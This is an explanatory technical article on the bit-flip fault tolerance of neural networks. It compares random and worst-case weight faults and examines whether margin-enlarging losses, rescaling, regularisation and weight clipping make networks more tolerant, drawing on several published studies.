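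One random bit flip reduces a language model's accuracy only slightly on average. *Not All Errors Are Equal* reports tests of three models on 13 tasks, with one flipped bit per trial and ten trials per question. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, average accuracy fell from 76.3% to 74.9% when the fault hit a weight while the model was reading the prompt. Weight faults reduced average accuracy most in writing code, where it fell from 42.4% to 37.4% on the HumanEval test.

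In the ARC experiment, each weight has 16 bits, so one random flip in 16 hits the top exponent bit. If every such flip reduced the model to guessing among four answers, accuracy would fall by about 3.2 percentage points on average. The measured drop was 1.4 points, so by this rough estimate, fewer than half of those flips did that much damage.

Accuracy is a poor measure of fault tolerance on tasks that a model can barely do. On XCOPA, which includes questions in languages such as Estonian and Haitian Creole, the models were close to guessing even without faults. Faults hardly changed their accuracy, although the answers may have changed often.

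Results from small fixed-point networks also bear on the one-sided limits. In *FKeras*, Weng, Meza and colleagues (2024) studied networks for chips that compress data beside the particle detectors at CERN, where radiation is about 1,000 times as strong as in space. Many weights tolerated bit flips, and a smaller, less accurate network had more sensitive bits than a larger one. Flipping a higher bit sometimes did less harm than flipping a lower one, so search methods that rely on this never happening missed some harmful bits.

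A one-sided limit can cause such exceptions even when the tolerant set has no hole, because flips of neighbouring bits can push a weight in opposite directions. Flips of the top two bits of B's weight did this in the 8-bit example.

### Average and worst-case tolerance

Random sign-bit flips can do far less damage than chosen ones. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026) flipped random sign bits in 48 ImageNet classifiers. For many of them, even 100,000 flips caused no consistent loss of accuracy. But two chosen flips removed 99.8% of ResNet-50's accuracy, and two in the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking lowered its score from 78% to zero.

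These results contradict Hong and colleagues, who argued that a sign flip could not do severe damage because it changes a typical parameter by at most 2. They tested only the top exponent bit in their ImageNet models, so they could not have found harmful sign flips there. A small δ does not rule out damage, because the threshold may also be small. A convolution weight, for example, acts at many positions in an image, and its errors pass through every later layer.

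Other experiments show a similar contrast.

| Networks | Average result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| S-box network after retraining | 1 failure in 8.25 million cases | 32 harmful cases remain |
| 32-bit LeNet-5 | About 1.5% of single flips lower accuracy by more than a tenth | A single flip lowers accuracy by more than 90% |
| OPT-125M with 8-bit weights | Most runs with random flips stay near normal | One flip can reproduce a collapse |
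| Small 8-bit digit classifiers | At least 99.2% of parameters proved safe | A harmful flip exists in 69 of 120 single-image checks |

The LeNet-5 row uses counts from Hong and colleagues, who found 28,902 harmful flips among the network's nearly two million bits. Those flips are spread over 47% of the parameters, usually one in each. A random flip therefore has about a 1.5% chance of being harmful, but an attacker who can choose the bit within a random parameter can do harm 47% of the time. The last two rows repeat the earlier results of Liu and Chen and Zhang and colleagues.

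Which figure matters depends on what causes the fault and how serious an error would be. If a million devices with the standard S-box network each suffered one random fault while processing one random input, about 26 would return a wrong byte. After retraining, the expected number would be about 0.12. But an attacker doesn't choose at random, and Alam and colleagues note that a single injected fault can be enough to break AES. For a cipher, the 32 remaining cases therefore matter more than the average rate.

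In the standard network, at most about a fifth of the second-layer weights can be harmful, but that could still give an attacker thousands of possible targets. After retraining, at most 32 weights can be harmful, which is few enough for a designer to protect, for example with triple modular redundancy. Weng and colleagues recommend this kind of selective protection because tripling everything adds 200% overhead.

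The height of a failure curve at a given fault size is the average failure rate over the inputs, and the point where the curve first leaves zero is the smallest threshold among them. Testing more inputs can lower that smallest threshold but never raise it. The S-box network has only 256 possible inputs, so its curves cover all of them. For an image classifier, the smallest threshold in a test set of 10,000 photographs is only an upper limit on the smallest threshold among the images it will classify in use.

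## Whether training for larger margins makes a network more tolerant

The argument for training with larger margins is that a fault changes the prediction only by closing a logit gap, and a larger gap takes a larger fault to close. Yayla and Kumar reason this way and set out to maximise the gap to every rival class on every training input.

The first step follows from the argmax rule. The second is true if the gap grows and nothing else changes. But training also changes the weights and activations, which determine how much a fault of a given size narrows the gap.

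### Same predictions, different thresholds

Multiplying the output layer's weights and biases by 10 in the running example makes every logit and every gap between logits ten times as large. The softmax probability of A rises from 0.867 to almost 1, but the network predicts the same class as before for every input.

The other multiplies the first layer's weights and biases by 10 and divides the output weights by 10. The activations become ten times larger, but the smaller output weights cancel this increase, so the logits do not change.

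| For the input (1, 2) | Original | Output layer × 10 | First layer × 10, output weights ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between A and B | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| B's bias: limit on increases | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| B's weight from neuron 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Limit on increases in that weight | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Neuron 1's bias: limit on decreases | 1.33 | 1.33 | 13.3 |
| Smallest threshold in the network | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.1 |

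In the second column of figures, the output thresholds are ten times larger, but so are the output weights, so B's weight from neuron 1 can still rise by just under twice its size. A fault proportional to the weight, such as a flipped sign or a drop to zero, therefore has the same effect on the prediction as in the original network. The hidden-layer thresholds do not change, because the larger output weights amplify a hidden error as much as they widen the gap.

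In the last column, the margin is the same as in the original network, but the smallest threshold has fallen from 0.67 to 0.1. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying any hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. This holds because ReLU(αz) = α × ReLU(z). The rescaling multiplies the thresholds of the neuron's incoming parameters by α and divides those of its outgoing weights by α.

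Rescaling can also make a network more tolerant. In the example, rescaling neuron 1 with α at about 1.22 raises the smallest threshold from 0.67 to 0.82, the highest value this kind of rescaling can reach here, while the margin stays at 2.

### The gap divided by the sensitivity

Tolerance depends on the logit gap divided by the sensitivity, which is how fast the gap shrinks as the fault grows. The exact conditions for single faults have this form, as does Evans and Tanner's bound, which divides the margin by a Lipschitz constant. Training can improve tolerance by enlarging the gap or reducing the sensitivity, but increasing both by the same factor leaves tolerance unchanged.

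Rescaling also affects bounds that measure a fault by an ordinary norm. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* notes that rescaling one of two networks can move their parameters arbitrarily far apart without changing what either computes, so such a bound can be arbitrarily pessimistic. The paper instead measures the change in path products, each of which multiplies the weights along one route from an input, or from a hidden bias, to an output. If no parameter changes sign, the sum of the absolute output changes is at most the total absolute change in the path products multiplied by the largest input magnitude or 1, whichever is larger.

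Suppose a fault raises B's weight from neuron 1 by δ. The two path products from the inputs through neuron 1 to B change by δ and 0.5δ, and the largest input value is 2, so B's logit rises by at most 3δ. This bound guarantees that the prediction is safe for δ below 2/3, while the exact limit is 1. After the second rescaling, the guaranteed limit is 0.067 and the exact limit is 0.1. Both have fallen tenfold, so the guarantee is no looser relative to the exact limit than before.

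Sensitivity to parameters is also different from sensitivity to inputs. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) set growing shares of the weights to zero in two versions of a small digit classifier, one trained ordinarily and one trained adversarially. Adversarial training adds deliberately altered images to the training data so that small changes to an image no longer alter its predicted class. The adversarially trained version lost accuracy at lower fault rates, and the difference became clear once more than 20% of the weights were zero.

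The evidence is weak because the results varied greatly between runs. With 40% of the weights at zero, the adversarially trained network averaged 70% accuracy over five runs, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. Still, moving the decision boundary away from the training images did not guarantee that the network would tolerate faults in its weights.

### When the number format limits rescaling

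The argument for larger margins is much stronger if the network cannot rescale its weights freely. The clearest case is a network with binary weights, where flipping an output weight always moves a logit by 2. The margin then directly limits how many such flips can occur before the predicted class changes.

A fixed-point format with a fixed range has a similar effect, because the possible errors stay the same size and no weight can grow beyond the range. Once the weights reach that limit, the network can increase the margin only by using them differently, for instance by having more neurons contribute to the winning class's logit.

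In many quantised networks, however, the software sets each layer's range to fit its largest weight rather than using a fixed range. Doubling the weights then doubles the step size and every error a bit flip can cause. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) similarly notes that shrinking the weights reduces the absolute errors but not the errors relative to the weights, and the network's decisions usually depend only on the relative errors.

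When the range is fixed, an engineer can defend against faults by rescaling the weights. Fuengfusin (2024), in *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, proposes multiplying weights by a constant before storing them and dividing by the same constant when reading them back. The division also shrinks any error that occurred while the weights were stored. The tests covered three formats, including the 8-bit fixed-point format from the earlier example, which ranges from −4 to just under 4.

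In that format, two of the eight possible flips in B's weight of 0.5 are dangerous, one raising it by 1 and the other by 2. If the weight is doubled and stored as 1, only one flip is dangerous. That flip raises the stored value by 2, which becomes 1 after halving and produces a tie. The other two weights into B, 1.5 and 1, also fit in the range when doubled, but A's weight of 2 does not, because 4 is just outside the range. Scaling weights up therefore helps little when they already use most of the range.

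### A hinge loss for binary networks

Buschjäger and colleagues trained binary networks for larger margins by changing the loss. They adapted the hinge loss from support vector machines, an older type of classifier that separates two classes by as wide a margin as possible. For each class, the modified loss is

max(0, b − t × y)

where y is the logit, t is +1 for the true class and −1 for every other class, and b is a number the designer chooses. The penalty disappears only when the true class's logit is at least b and every other logit is at most −b, so every gap is then at least 2b.

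The running example's logits of 5, 3 and 1 show how the loss works, although the example has three classes rather than two. If A is the true class and b is 4, the penalty is 0 for A, 4 + 3 = 7 for B and 4 + 1 = 5 for C. Training therefore keeps lowering the logits of B and C even though A's is already the largest.

The best value of b was 1,024 for a fully connected network that classified images of clothing from FashionMNIST. The last hidden layer had 2,048 neurons, so each logit lay between −2,048 and 2,048. An input that met the target would have a margin of at least 2,048, and its predicted class would stay the same after any 1,023 flips in the output weights, about 5% of those weights.

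The usual way to make networks tolerate bit errors is to flip random bits during training. Buschjäger and colleagues compared this method, using cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, with training on their hinge loss without flips. The hinge-loss networks were more accurate at error rates up to 10% on FashionMNIST and up to 5% on CIFAR-10. At higher rates, one convolutional FashionMNIST network did better when trained with cross-entropy and 20% flips, though its accuracy at those rates was considerably lower.

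Combining the two methods worked better still. On FashionMNIST, the error rate at which accuracy dropped sharply rose from 5% with the hinge loss alone to 20% for the fully connected network and 15% for the convolutional one. Accuracy without faults fell slightly, and it fell more on CIFAR-10.

Smaller values of b gave results much like those of ordinary cross-entropy, and larger ones reduced accuracy at low error rates. In the fully connected network, the best b fell from 1,024 to 128 as the rate of flips in training rose from zero to 30%. Training with flips may therefore have provided some of the tolerance that had previously come from the large margin.

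### Why larger margins at hidden neurons did not help

A hidden neuron in a binary network also has a margin, the distance between its weighted sum and the value at which its output switches. Enlarging this margin should stop faults before they reach the output layer. Buschjäger, Chen and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Towards Explainable Bit Error Tolerance of Resistive RAM-Based Binarized Neural Networks* by adding a penalty whenever any hidden neuron's margin on a training input was below a chosen value.

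The distances grew as intended, but accuracy fell at every bit error rate, including zero. Weakening the penalty only brought the results back towards those of an ordinary network. The researchers called the method unusable in its current form. They thought it failed mainly because it treated all neurons equally, even though a highly tolerant second layer can compensate for a fragile first one. In the later hinge-loss paper, Buschjäger and colleagues add that a switched neuron does harm only if it changes the predicted class.

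The hidden-layer conditions support both explanations. If a neuron has equal outgoing weights to the predicted class and a rival, switching it leaves the gap between the two classes' logits unchanged. A penalty that keeps such a neuron far from its switching point constrains the network without protecting the prediction. The penalty also pushes every neuron to stay far from its switching point on every input, which may make the network less able to distinguish similar images.

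In their study of tolerance metrics, however, Buschjäger and colleagues found that networks trained with bit flips had larger hidden distances, and that those with the largest distances kept their accuracy best as errors increased. This link was clearest in larger networks. Among small ones, the more tolerant networks were instead those whose neurons were more equally important, measured by how much accuracy fell when the researchers flipped one neuron's output. Training with flips may produce large hidden distances as a by-product, which would explain why enlarging them directly did not bring the same benefit.

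### The margin cross-entropy loss

Yayla and Kumar first tried the modified hinge loss on networks with 2 to 8 bits per weight. Accuracy was much lower than with cross-entropy, tolerance did not improve meaningfully, and training often failed to converge. They say the reasons are unclear but suspect the ReLU activations and the larger number of possible weight values. A ReLU network can meet the margin target by increasing its activations, which also makes it more sensitive to faults in its output weights. This rescaling could explain why tolerance did not improve, but it does not explain the lower accuracy.

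They therefore started from cross-entropy instead, which is minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of the true class. Larger gaps lower this loss, but by less and less as the gaps grow. In the running example, with A as the true class, the loss is 0.14 when the gaps are 2 and 4, and only about 0.00005 when they are 10 and 12, so widening them further would barely reduce it.

The margin cross-entropy loss, or MCEL, makes two changes. It replaces each logit y with

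u = L × tanh(y ÷ L)

where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function. For logits much smaller than L, u is almost equal to y, but it never goes beyond L or −L. MCEL then subtracts a margin m from the true class's value before computing the cross-entropy. With t for the true class and k for the others, the loss is

−log( e^(u(t) − m) ÷ (e^(u(t) − m) + the sum of e^(u(k))) )

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by its top gives an equivalent form that is easier to read:

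log(1 + the sum of e^(m − (u(t) − u(k))))

The loss stays high until the gaps exceed m. With L = 100 and m = 8, the example's loss rises from 0.14 to about 6.1, and the gaps have to grow to about 10 and 12 to bring it back to 0.14. Only the loss computation uses the tanh function and the margin, so the trained network runs exactly like any other.

### What the tanh bound prevents

Yayla and Kumar say that subtracting m is not enough without the bound. Softmax gives the same probabilities when all logits shift by the same amount, so they say the network could lower all its logits together instead of raising the true class's logit above the others.

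The second form of the loss shows that this explanation is wrong. Lowering all the logits by the same amount leaves every gap unchanged, so without the bound the loss stays the same, whatever the value of m. The network can, however, reduce the loss by rescaling. Multiplying the example's output layer by 10 changes no predictions but widens the gap between A and B from 2 to 20, which exceeds a margin of 8.

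The bound makes this harder because the gap between two bounded logits cannot exceed 2L. The required gap as a share of the available range is m ÷ (2L), which Yayla and Kumar call the relative logit separation. For L = 100 and m = 32, it is 16%. Too much rescaling also shrinks the gap when the leading logits have the same sign, because they all approach L. In the example, multiplying the output layer by 10 gives a bounded gap of about 17 between A and B, but multiplying it by 100 gives only 0.5.

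Rescaling can still increase the bounded gap. Lowering all three output biases by 4 changes the logits to 1, −1 and −3. Multiplying the output layer by 100 then gives a bounded gap of about 152, although the network makes the same predictions and its output weights are no more tolerant relative to their size. The same shift may not work as well for every input, but the tanh bound alone can't ensure that a larger gap brings more tolerance, and the limits on the weights matter more.

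### Results under random bit errors

Yayla and Kumar tested MCEL on four data sets, each with its own architecture.

| Data set | Images | Network |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Clothing | VGG3 |
| SVHN | House numbers | VGG7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | MobileNetV2 |
| Imagenette | Larger photographs, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | ResNet18 |

They trained all four networks with 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit weights, and also trained VGG3 and VGG7 in binary form. They flipped random bits in the weights only after training. With L fixed at 100, they tried powers of two up to 128, plus 192, for m and reported the values that gave the most tolerance. Ordinary cross-entropy has no such setting to tune, so the comparison slightly favours MCEL.

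MCEL networks generally kept more of their accuracy as errors increased. For example, at a bit error rate of 1%, the accuracy of 4-bit networks on FashionMNIST was 15.32 percentage points higher with MCEL than with cross-entropy. Among the binary networks, the modified hinge loss was slightly better than MCEL on FashionMNIST but worse on SVHN.

The hardest case was ResNet18 with 2-bit weights. Training was slow or unstable, and accuracy levelled off at about 60% even with ordinary cross-entropy, which left little room to widen the margins between classes. Yayla and Kumar blame the combination of small images, only four possible values per weight and the demand for a large margin.

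The gains were also smaller with 8-bit weights, and MCEL had limited success in making the 8-bit Imagenette network tolerant. Yayla and Kumar suggest that margins matter less when rounding the weights adds less noise. This can only be part of the explanation, because bit flips at the same error rate cause almost the same expected squared change in 4-bit and 8-bit weights with the same range.

Raising m beyond its best value brought no further tolerance and often reduced fault-free accuracy. Above 200, raising it usually made no measurable difference, because no bounded gap can reach 200. When m is well above every gap, the loss is roughly m minus the smallest gap, so a larger m only adds a constant to the loss, which does not affect training. The binary FashionMNIST network was an exception. It became more tolerant when m rose from 192 to 256, probably because its gaps were already close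 to 192.

### What the margins did during training

Yayla and Kumar also tracked the average margin over the training images. In the 4-bit networks, MCEL made it about 20 times as large as cross-entropy did on FashionMNIST and SVHN, and about three times as large on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. In the binary networks, it was about 30 times as large on FashionMNIST and 60 times on SVHN.

MCEL therefore enlarges margins. The 4-bit networks whose margins grew less also tolerated fewer errors, as expected if larger margins improve tolerance. But the networks also differ in architecture and task, so this comparison cannot show that the margins caused the difference in tolerance.

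A 20-fold increase in the margin did not bring a matching increase in tolerance. The effects of many random flips partly cancel, so their combined effect typically grows with the square root of their number. If every gap grew 20-fold and sensitivity stayed the same, a network should withstand roughly 400 times as many flips. For a network that already loses accuracy at a 1% error rate, that is impossible because it would mean flipping about four times as many bits as the network has. Sensitivity must have grown too, or the gaps most at risk must have grown much less than the average.

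We cannot use the average margin to distinguish these explanations. The inputs with the smallest gaps usually fail first, and they contribute little to an average. The average also does not measure the activations. If the activations and the gaps both grew 20-fold, the thresholds of the output weights would not change.

The tests also introduced many faults at once, since a 1% error rate in the 4-bit FashionMNIST network means more than 100,000 flipped bits. That the network survives so many errors, both small and large, suggests that most single flips are harmless, but one flip in a weight from a very active neuron could still change a prediction. An engineer could test this directly by comparing the output-weight thresholds of the MCEL and cross-entropy networks with the largest error a single flip can cause.

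### Penalties and limits on the weights

L2 regularisation takes the opposite approach by penalising squared parameters, which favours smaller weights. Smaller weights reduce sensitivity but may also shrink the gaps. The penalty also discourages both rescalings. The squares of the example's 21 parameters add up to 16.5. Multiplying the output layer by 10 raises the sum to about 1,180, and the second rescaling raises it to about 475.

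The penalty is also lowest when each hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing parameters have equal sums of squares. Rescaling the example's neurons to make these sums equal raises the smallest threshold from 0.67 to 0.70. This is below the best possible value of 0.82 but far above the 0.1 of the badly scaled version.

*Lifted Regression/Reconstruction Networks* (2020) compares two strengths of weight decay, a form of L2 regularisation, in classifiers of handwritten characters, and reports a case where smaller margins went with greater tolerance. The largest change guaranteed to leave the predicted class the same is the margin divided by the product of √2 and the Lipschitz constant.

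| MNIST digits | Median margin | Lipschitz constant | Median safe change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker weight decay | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 97.2% |
| Ten times stronger | 0.70 | 0.46 | 1.08 | 95.5% |

The margin fell by about a quarter, but the Lipschitz constant fell by half, so the guaranteed safe change grew by more than half. These figures concern changes to the input, so they are only an analogy for parameter faults. They still show that a penalty on weights can increase tolerance while reducing the margin, and that it can lower accuracy.

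The same mechanism may have helped the L2-regularised S-box network of Alam and colleagues. *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks* (2019) attributes the tolerance of well-regularised networks mainly to the smaller spread of their parameter values. Spread has the same weakness as the margin, because rescaling changes it without changing any prediction.

Penalties can also be hard to use. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) tested L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, and found that training accuracy fell below 10% when the penalty's coefficient exceeded 0.002. A loss designed to make the network resist weight errors gave better results than L1 or L2 regularisation.

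The clearest evidence that large gaps and limited weights together make a network more tolerant comes from *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*. The paper used weight clipping, which keeps every weight between a fixed maximum and its negative during training. It trained with cross-entropy loss, which rewards high probabilities for the correct class, and these require large gaps. Since no single weight could become large, the network had to use more of its weights to produce those gaps. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with 8-bit weights.

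| Training | Test error without faults | Test error at a 1% bit error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 4.3% | 32.1% |
| Weights clipped at 0.15 | 4.4% | 13.1% |
| Weights clipped at 0.05 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Weights clipped at 0.025 | 7.1% | 8.2% |
| Clipped at 0.15, with label smoothing | 4.7% | 29.4% |

Smaller weights alone do not explain the improvement, because the quantisation range adapted to the weights, which kept bit errors just as large in proportion. The last row tests the role of the gaps by using label smoothing, which trains the network to give the true class a probability of 0.9 instead of 1 and so no longer rewards very large gaps. Most of the benefit disappeared, even though the weights had the same limit as in the second row.

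Clipping the weights too tightly, at 0.025, prevented the network from reaching high probabilities and raised its error even without faults. A separate limit for each layer worked better than one limit for the whole network, because some layers normally need much larger weights than others. With the best per-layer limits in this comparison, the error was 4.7% without faults and 6.5% at a 1% bit error rate, which corresponds to about 440,000 flipped bits across the network's 5.5 million weights.
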